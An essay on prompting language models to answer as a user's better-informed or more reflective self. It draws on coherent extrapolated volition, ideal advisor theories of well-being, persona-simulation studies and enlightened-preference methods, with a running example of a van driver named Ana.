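# Prompting a model to answer as a person's better-informed or more reflective self

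## Volition, idealized selves and prompted personas

People sometimes ask what they would want if they knew more, had longer to think, or were closer to the person they hope to become. A user can now put that question to a language model by telling it to answer as the user's better-informed or more reflective self. Such an instruction is an idealizing prompt, and each advantage the imagined self has over the actual one, such as knowing more, is an idealizing condition. These conditions come mainly from philosophical theories, going back to the nineteenth century, about what is good for a person, and from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what goal to give a machine far more capable than any human.

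### Fred and the boxes

Yudkowsky's essay introduces its main idea, volition, with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but in a sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this sense of wanting "volition".

If Fred asks for box A but the diamond is in box B, a friend who knows this could tell him, let him look inside, give him box B, quietly move the diamond into box A, or let him learn from the mistake. A friend who wants to help can't hand over box A and see no problem. Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways: Fred will be disappointed, and box B would have made him happier; he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen differently; he wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and asked for A only because of a guess; and he would have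 asked for B had he known one simple fact.

The four descriptions agree in this case, but they can disagree in others. If Fred were given a drug that made him delight in empty boxes, he would feel neither disappointment nor regret, but it would still be true that he chose box A to get a diamond that was somewhere else. The fourth description is about what Fred would choose under a condition that doesn't actually hold, and it is the one Yudkowsky extends to harder cases.

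In one of those harder cases, Fred is a hunter-gatherer with no notion of computers, and he is asked what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Learning one missing fact would not be enough for him to answer. He would need years of education, new skills, and answers to moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different courses of education would probably lead him to write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize the person who wrote any of them. His present wishes still have some bearing on the answer. He has never heard of a paperclip or a solar system, but he would not want anyone to build a machine that filled the solar system with paperclips.

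Yudkowsky calls the step from the actual Fred to the imagined one "extrapolation". He offers three measures of how far to trust it, and admits they are makeshift.

*Spread* is unpredictability. An extrapolated wish has spread if, for example, a person has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow and nothing anyone could learn today would settle whether they will. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when a person would not want a banana if given one but would complain indignantly if refused one. *Distance* is measured from the person's actual decision, and it is the difficulty of explaining the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once they heard the explanation. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would look obvious in retrospect. At long distance, they would find the wish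 incomprehensible rather than annoying or outrageous.

How far an extrapolated self is from the present person also affects what the extrapolation can justify. Suppose there is an 80% chance that an unimaginably distant future self will prize cheesecake, for reasons no one alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. He is stricter about extrapolating for a friend, and advises against going past the point where the friend would readily agree.

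### The clauses of the formula

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligent AI should begin by working out what humankind would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". He calls the wording poetic and then explains it clause by clause.

The example of the boxes illustrates *knew more*. The essay adds that Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be bewildered to find box A empty. His volition is then muddled, and supplying the fact doesn't straightforwardly settle what he would want.

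*Thought faster* requires no new facts. In Yudkowsky's example, a person plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought would see and prefer a simple method using three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to cover thinking smarter as well as longer, and notes that the less the present self can understand the result, the greater its distance from that self.

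The third clause has the most elaborate example. Fred decides to murder Steve, and explains that Steve hurts people and someone must stop him. An observer who could look inside Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and has made up the justification. Fred also believes that hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill, and hopes to grow into someone who doesn't hate. That hope would deepen over the years, and a Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is no part of Fred's volition, and classes this as a medium-distance judgement. This example differs greatly from the boxes because the extrapolation removes a desire Fred really has, based on his desire to be a different sort of person, and someone has to decide which desire counts as his volition.

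The wish to be better can also make a person harder or easier to predict. Someone who hasn't decided what kind of person to become leaves thousands of later choices open, which increases the spread. But someone who can't decide whether to move to Detroit or Salt Lake City might predictably move to Australia if they were a nicer person.

Yudkowsky includes the phrase *had grown up farther together* because nobody develops in isolation. People argue with and influence each other, sometimes for the better, and the extrapolation should include this. It need not include every influence. For example, people might not want it to include the influence of the most appealing possible trash-talk television show.

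The remaining clauses cover how to combine different people's wishes and how to run the procedure. When humanity's future depends on decisions it has not yet made, the AI should keep options open. When people disagree, the strength and clarity of a preference count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong and clear preference in 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60%. The procedure should also check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before counting it, and it should be able to rewrite itself if people would want that. Working out what one person would think doesn't require most of the rules for combining wishes, but it still requires deciding which of that person's desires count.

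*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, divides the individual version into three directions. The first is more knowledge. For example, a friend asks for orange juice, but the refrigerator has only lemonade, so the helper brings that. The second is considering more arguments. Someone might give up a feud after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. The third is reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and to some degree self-control. A man who campaigns to outlaw green shoes, and believes he does so out of goodness, might change his mind if he could see a printout of his own bitterness towards the people who wear them. The restatement no longer lists the wish to be a better person separately, but self-knowledge covers much of it. Arbital concedes that self-control raises the question of which parts of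 a person should control the others.

### Ideal advisors

Philosophers had been working on the single-person question for much longer, as part of the theory of well-being, which concerns what is ultimately good for a person (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Well-Being*). One answer is the ideal advisor theory. Norlin (1995), reviewing a critique of the theory by Connie Rosati, says it holds roughly that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she fully grasped, in imagination as well as intellect, her situation and the ways her life might go.

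Sidgwick gives an early version in *Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He defines a man's good on the whole as what he would *now* desire if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to him and adequately realized them in imagination. He starts from the suggestion, which he credits to Hobbes, that a man's good is whatever he desires. But a man may desire champagne that he knows will disagree with him, because he foresees the bad effects without feeling them in advance. Sidgwick also rejects defining a man's good as whatever he won't regret. Some kinds of conduct change what people desire, so a man may live out "the life of a contented pig" and never wish for anything else.

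Sidgwick calls this an intelligible and admissible reading of "good", and likes that it refers only to actual or hypothetical facts. But he thinks it is closer to common sense to define a person's good as what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. The two readings could lead to different advice, because a fully informed person may still want something foolish. The second reading requires the imagined self to meet a standard of reasonableness, which somebody has to define.

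Richard Brandt took the first route in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), but replaced the state of mind Sidgwick had described with a procedure. Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires* that Brandt called it "cognitive psychotherapy". The person repeatedly confronts a desire with the relevant information, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt excluded the prestige of an adviser, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced states such as relaxation, because any of these could introduce someone's values along with the facts. A desire is rational if it would survive the procedure or arise from it, and irrational if it would not survive.

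Oddly, Brandt's test counts a compulsive eater's craving for food as rational if it persists when he knows exactly what the eating does to him. Sennett treats this result as a serious mistake. Brandt knew about it and accepted it because he thought people learn some desires so firmly in childhood that no amount of information will dislodge them.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of himself and his surroundings. The resulting person, A+, is then asked what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition. In Railton's example, Lonnie is a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He is dehydrated, and milk would make things worse because it is hard to digest. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear fluids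 and how quickly they would help. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to drink the clear fluids.

What A+ wants for himself may be quite different from what he wants for A, because becoming ideal has changed his needs. For example, A+ does not want more information because he already has all of it, but he may well want A to look things up. Railton's theory therefore supports asking a model what an all-knowing version of the user would advise the user to do, but not what that version would like.

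Railton also admits that giving a person the knowledge and powers of A+ may disturb his psychology so much that it changes the interests one hoped to observe. He compares this with the ordinary problem that asking people about their preferences, or getting them to reflect, tends to alter the preferences they report. He takes the difficulty as a reason for caution but not for scepticism.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to this whole family of accounts because a crazy aim, such as counting blades of grass, might survive any amount of fact and logic. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's account either lacks a normative hold on people or is circular.

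### Defining a person's good and estimating it

How much such objections matter depends on what the ideal self is used for. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) distinguish two uses in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. Ideal advisor theorists use it to *define* what it means for something to be good for a person, and a definition has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case. Yudkowsky's proposal, applied to one person, uses it to *estimate* what is good for them, which requires only reasonable accuracy. For example, a person's informed selves at different ages may disagree. A definition has to specify whose judgment is final, but an estimate based on a vote among several of them can still be useful.

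Muehlhauser and Williamson also distinguish an idealized agent from an extrapolated one. An idealized agent has certain perfections, such as unlimited speed of thought, regardless of how it got them. An extrapolated agent is what a particular person would become after certain changes or experiences, such as Fred after learning one more fact, and it need not be perfect.

In practice, defining and estimating are harder to separate. Railton uses the ideal self in an account of what is good for someone, but he thinks the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make the fluids good for him, and Lonnie-Plus wants them because of those facts. Likewise, an ideally informed physicist would put the chance of a certain radioactive decay at one in five because that is the chance, and the physicist's opinion doesn't make it so. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses extrapolation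 both to define what is right and to estimate it. It holds that "right", as a person uses the word, refers to whatever a full extrapolation of that person would return. Nobody can run the full extrapolation, but a trustworthy approximation would count as evidence. If a sufficiently intelligent AI reported that you would not want to eat cows after thinking about it for a while, that would be evidence about whether eating cows is right.

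A comment beneath Muehlhauser and Williamson's article describes how the estimate might be made in principle. One would build a model that accurately predicts the person's decisions, separate their ultimate values from their beliefs about the world, replace the beliefs with more accurate ones, and run the model again with the same values. If a man is about to drink a glass of bleach, thinking it is water, the second run would show that he wants water. The commenter concedes that real human decision-making is probably too messy to divide so neatly.

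### Language models, prompts and personas

A language model does nothing so explicit. It is a very large set of numbers, which developers adjust using an enormous quantity of text until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. It writes by predicting a piece, adding it to the text, and predicting again. After this initial training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, which gives chat assistants their helpful manner and many of their habits of judgement.

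The *prompt* is the text that the model receives before it writes, including the question, any instructions, any pasted documents, and often standing instructions from the company that runs the service. A *persona* is a character that the prompt tells the model to speak as. It may be described by a list of traits, a few demographic facts ("a retired nurse of 68 from a small town") or a whole biography. Adding a persona changes the text that the model has to continue but not the model's stored numbers, and the answer then depends on what training has linked with people of that description. An idealizing prompt describes a hypothetical person, the user after learning or reflection that never took place.

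Prompting a model to answer as a person's better-informed self doesn't guarantee that the person's values stay fixed while their beliefs improve. Yudkowsky made a related point that a procedure could be called extrapolation even if it pictured Fred as a potted plant and interpreted the waving of the leaves. He also wanted an AI to leave a question pending when spread and muddle grew too large. A chat assistant that has to give one answer will usually do so, even when the person is unpredictable.

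Philosophers have begun to consider such systems as personal advisers. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, discusses them in terms of aspiration and akrasia (acting against one's own better judgement).

A model's *default position* on a question is the answer it gives when the prompt doesn't describe anyone. This may be a clear yes or no, or a careful refusal to take sides. The term doesn't imply that the model believes anything. The default reflects the training text and the developers' later choices, so it isn't a neutral baseline or an average of human opinion, and it can vary with the wording of the question.

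Suppose Ana drives a delivery van and opposes a charge on vehicles entering the city centre. A current-self prompt describes Ana and asks the model to predict her answer as she is now, and the model returns "oppose". An idealizing prompt adds that she has studied the evidence on traffic and thought it over for a month, and the model returns "support". The difference between the two answers is the shift. A third prompt asks the question without mentioning Ana, and the model again returns "support". The shift may reflect something about Ana, who perhaps cares most about delivering on time and would welcome emptier roads. Or the added sentence may only have reduced the influence of her description, so that the model returned the answer it gives when no person is described.

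## Which conditions can be written as instructions

Ana, the van driver who opposes a charge on vehicles entering the city centre, could write an idealizing prompt for herself. It would have four parts: a description of her, an idealizing condition, a question, and the form she wants the answer to take. She might give each part a paragraph:

> I am 46 and drive a van for a parcel firm, which pays me per delivery. I live on the edge of the city with my two children. Last spring I said in a survey that I oppose new road charges, that the city's air is bad for children, and that what I want most from work is to finish on time. Imagine a version of me who has studied the evidence on how such charges affect traffic, air and drivers' earnings, and has thought about it for a month. The council is asking residents whether it should charge vehicles that enter the centre on weekdays. Predict what that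 version of me would reply. Answer "support" or "oppose", and give the main reason in one sentence.

Each part involves choices that can change the answer. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), earlier research found that simulated individuals' responses depend on how the prompt presents the personal details, how many it includes, and whether the model reasons before answering. Nobody seemed to have compared these choices systematically, so the study crossed them with three models, for 60 combinations.

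A prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) has much the same parts as Ana's, but no idealizing condition. It gives the model a participant's details and up to seven messages the participant has already rated, then asks for a rating of a new one. One of its rules is to stay faithful to past ratings. Ana can't simply adopt that rule, because her condition is meant to let the answer depart from her record. But without it, the model has no guidance on which of her three survey opinions should stay the same after a month of study. It could keep her wish to finish on time and drop her opposition to charges, or keep both.

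The form of the answer matters too. If an informed Ana would be almost as likely to oppose the charge as to support it, a model that must choose between two words can't show how close the likelihoods are. Ana could ask for percentages or allow "cannot tell".

### Predicting, speaking and advising

In her last paragraph, Ana asks for a prediction. She could instead write "Reply as that version of me" or "Tell me what that version of me would advise me to reply". The imagined person is the same each time, but the answers may differ.

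A prediction about Ana can express doubt by giving, say, a 60% chance that she would support the charge. People seldom give odds on their own opinions, so a model answering as Ana will tend to produce a settled view, and probably a story about how she came to hold it, even if the description of her supports neither.

Asking a model to answer as a person rather than about them may not do much on its own. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) compared prompts telling models to answer as a member of a demographic group ("You are a Hispanic woman") with prompts telling them to answer about one ("Think of a Hispanic woman"). For the model that matched real survey answers best, the average distance from those answers was 0.14 with either wording, against 0.25 for random answers. Presenting the same details as an interview, in which the person had already answered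 questions about themselves, reduced the distance to 0.12 when the prompt named the group explicitly. However, these personas were ordinary people choosing from fixed options, and a model answering in free text as an idealized person has much more room to invent a tone and a biography.

An ideal self's advice can differ from her own view because, as Railton argued, what she wants for herself may not be what she wants for the actual person. An Ana who has studied the evidence might support the charge but advise the present Ana to support it only with an exemption for drivers paid per delivery, or to find out whether her firm would cover the cost before replying. Asking for advice can also lead the model to answer as it usually does when advising people, as can asking it to act as trustee of someone's long-term interest.

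Only predictions about the actual Ana can be scored. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) simulated over 2,000 people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then compared the simulations' answers with the people's own. The simulations averaged 71.72% accuracy over 17 tasks, about 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. The Ana who has studied for a month can't fill in a questionnaire, so no one could tell whether a model's predictions about her were wrong.

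### Stated and supplied conditions

Ana's condition is *stated*, meaning that she asserts that her imagined self has studied the evidence but doesn't provide any. In LessWrong's *normative extrapolated volition*, the conditions are questions people ask themselves, such as "What if I knew more?", and anyone can turn such a question into a stated condition in a few words.

A *supplied* condition takes more work because the prompt, or the system around it, has to help meet it. For example, Ana could paste a summary of the traffic studies into her prompt. In an experiment in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), human participants watched a documentary and their simulated counterparts received its script. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) used the briefing materials from a 2019 deliberative poll of 526 American voters, which made it possible to compare simulated changes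 of opinion with real ones.

When Ana only states the condition, the model has to work out what the evidence shows. It may have learned a good deal about road charges, and Arbital even words the condition as knowing "everything the AI knew". But the model can also skip the evidence and give the conclusion that well-informed people are supposed to reach. If Ana supplies the studies, she can remove one and see whether the answer changes. The model still has to predict what she would make of the studies, because she hasn't read them herself.

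The clauses of Yudkowsky's formula differ in how much a user can do beyond stating the condition. Consistency belongs with them because it means removing muddle, though the formula has no separate clause for it.

| Condition | As a stated condition | What the user or system can supply | What remains missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew more | "who has studied the evidence" | The facts, pasted in or found by a search | How this person would weigh them |
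| Thought faster | "who has thought about it for a month" | Room for the model to reason before it answers | Assurance that the reasoning resembles the person's |
| Were more consistent | "whose opinions fit together" | A check of the person's stated opinions against each other | Which of two conflicting opinions the person would give up |
| Were more the people we wished we were | "who is as patient as I hope to be" | The person's own account of the character they want | Whatever they left out of that account |
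| Had grown up farther together | "who has talked this over with others for years" | Simulated partners, or records of real conversations | The influence of real people on this one |
| Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated | "improved in the ways I would want" | The person's own choice of conditions, made beforehand | A neutral way to extrapolate that choice |

A consistency check can find the tension between Ana's worry about the air and her opposition to charges, but can't resolve it, because she may think the city should pay for cleaner air in some other way.

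The wished-for character is harder to write as an instruction, because a prompt contains only what its writer knows and is willing to include. In Yudkowsky's murder example, only an observer who can look into Fred's mind sees his hatred. If Fred wrote his own idealizing prompt, he would presumably include his justification instead of the hatred, and the model would extrapolate from that.

### Growing up together

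Yudkowsky added this clause to avoid extrapolating someone who had made every decision "alone in a padded cell". If Ana writes that she has discussed road charges with her neighbours for years, a single model has to invent the neighbours, their arguments and her reactions.

A more elaborate system can give each participant a separate copy of the model. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) includes a prompt that places the model in a citizens' assembly, with instructions to engage with the others' arguments, direct its own arguments towards the common good and avoid agreeing too early. These instructions are easy to write, but it is much less clear that the copies then influence each other.

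Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this with Korean personas and policy questions in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They formed groups of six personas, three on each side of a question, and had each persona speak once per round for three rounds. After every round they asked each persona privately for its position. Personas responded to each other more as the rounds went on, and 35 to 50% of them changed sides. They then reran the discussions as "sealed monologues", in which each persona saw only its own earlier contributions. The groups' final positions were nearly the same. In five of the six models, the average difference between the two versions was at most half the smallest change a single group can show.

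Most of the movement also occurs in the padded cell. Talking had a small effect, about a third of a persona per room beyond random variation, mostly on the one question that really divided the personas. On six of seven questions, rooms finished surprisingly close together whether they began unanimous for one side, unanimous for the other or evenly split. But personas changed sides far less often when they restated their starting position in one line. Ana's prompt repeats her opposition to road charges. Her set-up is different, but whether she includes that line could affect the answer more than any conversation she asks the model to imagine.

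### Choosing how to be extrapolated

*Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* is hard to write as an instruction for a different reason. The other clauses describe the imagined person, but this one is a rule for choosing that description, so it has to be applied before the prompt is written. By the time the model reads Ana's prompt, she has already decided that her better self has more evidence and more time, rather than, for example, more loyalty to other drivers. She could add "improve me in whatever ways I would want", but the model would then have to predict which improvements she would want. It would have to either use her present wishes or refine them with another method of extrapolation.

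In a forum discussion of extrapolated volition under Oleg Trott's post *Alignment: "Do what I would have wanted you to do"*, one participant cites Richard Ngo's remark that "there is no canonical way to scale" a human up. Someone has to choose which changes make a person wiser, and different choices, or the same changes in a different order, may lead to different values. Another participant replies that people already have views about which kinds of reflection improve their preferences by their own standards, and that applying those views is the core of extrapolated volition. A commenter quoted in the thread accepts that slightly different procedures could produce very different results, but still expects a random pick among the reasonable ones to turn out pretty well.

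I find the reply persuasive as far as it goes, but it puts the work back on the user.

 

Ana can choose her conditions before she sees any answer, then run the prompt again with different conditions to find out how much the answer depends on them.

### The missing text

Trott's proposal was close to an idealizing prompt. He suggested giving a very capable language model the goal of doing what a chosen person, "having considered this carefully for a while", would have wanted. The goal refers to the person as they were before any superintelligent AI existed.

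A commenter objected that the model would not do this. The objection concerns a *base model*, which has been trained only to predict text and so continues any prompt with what would probably follow it on the internet. If the prompt is the title "Notes From a Prompt Factory", a better model is more likely to write fiction, because it is more likely to recognise that prompt factories don't exist and that a real page with that title would be fiction. The model can be trusted to explain why there are infinitely many primes, because plenty of people have written correct proofs, but not to write blueprints for a working fusion power plant, because all the existing ones are wrong or invented.

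A base model that speaks as the informed Ana can only imitate people who imagined a wiser self, in letters to their younger selves, self-help books and novels, because nobody's idealized self has ever written anything.

Trott replied that one could just as well describe humans as clumps of molecules, and that language models absorb the explicit and tacit knowledge of millions of authors. The objector accepted that models have this knowledge. But a base model uses it to predict what people would write under such a heading, and Trott's reply doesn't really address this.

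A better reply is that people mostly use models with further training. Developers reward models for reaching correct answers in mathematics and programming, and models trained this way now solve problems whose solutions nobody had written. Developers can also train a model to reason about values. The Astral Codex Ten post *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* describes how OpenAI did this. OpenAI had a model reason at length about whether responses to difficult requests fit a written list of values, then selected the best reasoning and trained the final model on it. The post suggests, half-seriously, that the list could just tell the model to think hard about humankind's coherent extrapolated volition and act on it.

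This answers the general objection, because a model doesn't need a text by the informed Ana if it can reason from her aims and the traffic evidence. But developers can check proofs and reward the correct ones, whereas nobody can check what Ana would think after a month of study. Training therefore provides no comparable correction when the model reasons well from a mistaken idea of her.

The forum post *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* also argues that the extra training has a drawback, because a model optimized for reward is "hardly" predicting anything. The post proposes training models as "amplifiers", which predict what the user would have produced with more time, energy or resources. The user would ask what essay on the Civil War they would write after several hours of research, instead of requesting the essay directly.

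The post argues that such predictions become less well defined as the imagined situation gets stranger. Someone could easily spend a few hours on a short story, so there is a fact about what they would write. It is harder to say what they would write if they had a year, and quite unclear what they would produce if they spent a year perfecting one email to a manager. If they could pay for help, other people with their own aims would be involved. On this view, Ana would do better to ask what she would think after an evening with four pages of evidence than what she would think if fully informed.

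The author tried the method by giving Claude Opus 4 some past writing, an outline of the post, and a prompt meant to suppress its assistant manner. The draft saved time but needed significant edits. A commenter wondered whether the prompt had really removed the assistant persona or the assistant was only playing along.

### Leike's proposal

Another response to the missing text is to have people produce some of it. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values*, Jan Leike (2023) described a way to do this, which he called a concrete step towards extrapolated volition with the language models then available. He was concerned with how AI systems should settle questions that divide a whole society, rather than with what one user would want.

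Under the plan, developers first collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should respond to a contentious request. They pay people from varied backgrounds to study the questions with help from an AI assistant, discuss them and reach a decision. The developers record the whole process, and each participant writes a page or two about the experiences and convictions behind their views. The developers then train a model to imitate each participant's contributions given that background. For a new question, copies of the model given different backgrounds hold a simulated discussion, and some voting or bargaining rule combines the results.

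Leike imagined a button beside each ChatGPT answer that users could press to dispute the answer and start such a discussion. Real assemblies cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so they could never cover millions of questions. He wanted people to stay involved in important decisions. He thought the best test of the simulation, and the most expensive, was whether it reached the same decisions as a real assembly.

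The recordings would show people learning and arguing, which is more than a base model has to work from when it simulates a wiser self. But they would be limited to what the participants managed in the time they had. To go further, Leike suggested an idealizing prompt, which would give the model more computation and ask it to pretend to be a smarter, more thoughtful and more engaged human. However, people's values tend to change as they become more educated and learn to think more critically, and he didn't know how to make simulated people better at deliberating without also changing their values. For representing what people value now, he preferred to wait until real people changed their minds and then record them again, even though this would limit moral progress to human speed.

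## Knowing more

Ana's firm offers her a job in its parcel depot, with a fixed wage and fixed hours. She is inclined to turn it down, but wonders what she would decide if she knew more. That could mean several things, and each needs its own instruction:

> I think the depot shift starts at five in the morning, but it actually starts at eight. Predict whether I would take the job if I knew that.

> Here are four pages on what drivers and depot staff earn, how often they get hurt and how long they stay. Predict what I would decide after reading and understanding them.

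> Predict what I would decide if I knew what a year in the depot would be like for me as well as I know what driving is like.

In each case, the prompt has to specify what the imagined Ana learns and leave the rest of her as she is, except where the learning changes her.

Ana's false belief about the start time is easy to correct. Someone gives the model the right time, and the model only has to predict how much that time matters to her. Ana can also read the correction herself and see whether the prediction was right.

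General knowledge takes more work to add. The model can supply much of it, from its training or from a search, but someone has to choose what goes into the four-page summary. A summary that opens with injuries may lead to a different answer from one that opens with pay.

The model can draw on what other people have written about depot work, but it can't give Ana the experience of a year in the depot. She won't know what the work is like for her until she does it.

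Philosophers disagree about how well informed the imagined self must be. According to Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Bernard Williams requires only that she have no false beliefs, while David Lewis requires that she can imagine her options accurately, whether or not she knows every fact. A *full information account* requires the most, namely that she have all the information about the world and about what each option would be like as part of her life. Sidgwick had called this a "perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual".

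Sobel wants the forecast because an ill-informed desire is, in a sense, for something other than what the person would get. A woman may long to marry her high school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible, so the marriage she wants is different from the one she would have. The forecast can also reveal a good that the person doesn't want yet. For example, someone with no desire for pineapple might be a person who would love it once they tasted it.

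David Enoch objects that correcting desires makes sense only if there is already a right answer to find. People charge a watch's battery so that it shows the right time, which doesn't depend on the watch. But if a person's desires are what make things good for her, Enoch asks why we shouldn't use the desires she already has. Sobel replies that a person can still be right or wrong about what an option would be like. Careful ice cream tasters, for example, cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours to learn what each one tastes like, without any view about which should win. Someone who uses an idealizing prompt only to estimate what is good for her can accept the watch comparison, because she already thinks there is a right answer to find.

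### Enlightened preferences

Political scientists were estimating what people would want if they knew more well before language models existed. They call the results "enlightened preferences". The economist Bryan Caplan gives a plain account of the method in *Extending the Enlightened Preference Approach*. A survey tests people's knowledge of politics, for example by asking how many senators each state has. It also asks for their opinions on policy, and records their income, gender, race, party and so on. The researcher then fits an equation that predicts opinion from knowledge and the other characteristics. In its simplest form the equation is:

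> *P* = *a* + *bK* + *cD* + *dKD*

*P* is the probability that a person supports the policy. *K* is the person's knowledge score, from 0 to 1, and *D* is a characteristic such as occupation. The last term lets the effect of knowledge vary between groups. After estimating *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* from the survey, the researcher sets *K* to 1 for everyone, leaves *D* unchanged, and averages the predictions.

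Suppose a survey in Ana's city about the charge on vehicles gives *P* = 0.40 + 0.30*K* − 0.20*D* + 0.10*KD*, where *D* is 1 for people who drive for a living and 0 for everyone else. Drivers average 0.3 on *K*, so the equation puts their support at 32%. Other residents average 0.5, which gives 55%. If one resident in ten is a driver, 53% of the city supports the charge. Setting *K* to 1 for everyone raises support to 60% among drivers and 70% among other residents, or 69% overall. Researchers normally use a curved version of the equation that keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but the steps are the same.

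In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences*, Althaus (1998) applied the method to policy questions from the American National Election Studies of 1988 and 1992. He concluded that low and uneven knowledge often causes opinion surveys to misrepresent the mix of voices in a society. Larry Bartels used a similar method to estimate how fully informed Americans would have voted for president.

The main objection is that knowledgeable people differ from others in ways that the survey doesn't measure. If every curious resident scores 1 and 70% of them support the charge, while every incurious resident scores 0 and 40% support it, the fitted value of *b* is 0.30. It would still be 0.30 if learning had changed nobody's mind and curiosity simply made people both follow the news and welcome new policies. Controlling for income or education removes this error only to the extent that those characteristics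 are correlated with curiosity.

Opinions can also lead to knowledge. Caplan's example is that people who know a lot about reptiles buy more of them, probably because they liked reptiles first. He thinks this matters less in politics, because few people study international trade for fun.

In *Erikson, Althaus, and Why I'm Grateful to be in Econ*, Caplan quotes Robert Erikson, a political scientist who was unconvinced by Althaus's work and found the results an odd mixture. The simulated informed public was more supportive of free markets and taxation but more opposed to government services. Knowledge might produce that combination, perhaps by making people worry about deficits, but so might another trait that well-informed people share.

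A prompt that describes Ana as someone "who has studied the evidence" may do much the same as setting *K* to 1. In a model's training text, people who have studied traffic policy also tend to have particular kinds of education, jobs and politics, and the phrase may bring all of these into the answer. Nobody can tell from the prompt what the model held constant, whereas critics of a regression can read its list of controls and argue about what is missing.

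A prompt that supplies the evidence has an advantage over a quiz about senators, which measures general knowledge and can't show which fact would change Ana's mind. Removing one of the traffic studies from her prompt tests the effect of that study, though only on the model. Deliberative polls come closer to measuring the real effect of learning, because they question the same people before and after they study an issue.

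Neither method supplies much information about what it would be like to live under a policy, which some political scientists want included. *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, a later book by Althaus, quotes Jane Mansbridge's account of people's interests as the preferences they would have with perfect information, including the hindsight they would gain from living out each choice before making it.

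### Can anyone know what every life is like?

Sobel argues that no single person could have all that hindsight. He made the case in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Muehlhauser and Williamson set out the steps:

1. An ideal advisor has to know accurately what each life open to the person would be like.
2. Nobody can know some lives accurately without living them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. Sobel's example is a first kiss. Someone who has already had many can't find out what a different first kiss would have been like.
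4. The advisor therefore can't just live the lives in turn. She would have to forget each one before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end.
5. By then her outlook would be so different from the one she had while living a given life that she might misjudge it. The process might also drive her mad.

If all this is right, nobody's preferences could settle which life is best for the person. Don Loeb makes a similar case on more practical grounds, arguing that learning enough would take lifetimes and that the verdict might keep changing with more information.

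One reply is that living a life may be a poor way to judge it. In a comment beneath *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Yudkowsky points out that if he were addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was a great idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. He would rather judge the future experience by his present values, including how much he now cares about satisfying desires he doesn't yet have. Likewise, a year in the depot might make Ana fond of routine, and the present Ana would have some say in how much that fondness counts. Yudkowsky admits that this only shifts the problem to working out how a procedure can care about a future self without taking on that self's cravings.

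Muehlhauser and Williamson avoid the amnesia by having each version of the person live only one life. Following an idea of Nick Bostrom's, they imagine simulating many versions, which start from different ages, develop along different paths, and vote and trade in a parliament. But no version can compare all the lives from experience, so each may overrate or underrate parts of its own. If most of the possible lives drove people insane, a randomly chosen parliament would also be mostly insane. A commenter adds that nobody thinks a vote settles how to compare the well-being of different people, so it is unclear why it would settle this for different versions of one person.

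Ana could try a crude parliament of her possible selves by asking the model for the views of an Ana who took the job, one who kept driving and one who retrained. If they disagree, she has learned something about how much her possible selves' views differ, at least in the model's answers.

Sobel also worries that an advisor used to a perfect existence might see the actual person's life as most people would see their own after severe brain damage, and decide that the person would be better off dead. Yudkowsky attributes this to the way people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to their own position, and typically feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An advisor who didn't make that comparison wouldn't see the ordinary life as a terrible loss. Muehlhauser and Williamson are less sure that their parliament escapes the objection.

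Connie Rosati's arguments concern how much the advisor would have to change. According to Norlin, Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. For example, a woman who lacks empathy might freely tell her friends their faults. Her advisor would need empathy to know how this feels to them, and might then want her to stop. But without that empathy, the woman may have no reason to care what the advisor wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

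Rosati also doubts that such an advisor is possible. To compare a life of sympathy with a life of resolute obtuseness, the advisor would have to appreciate each life as a person suited to it would. Anyone who could do both would be so changeable that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

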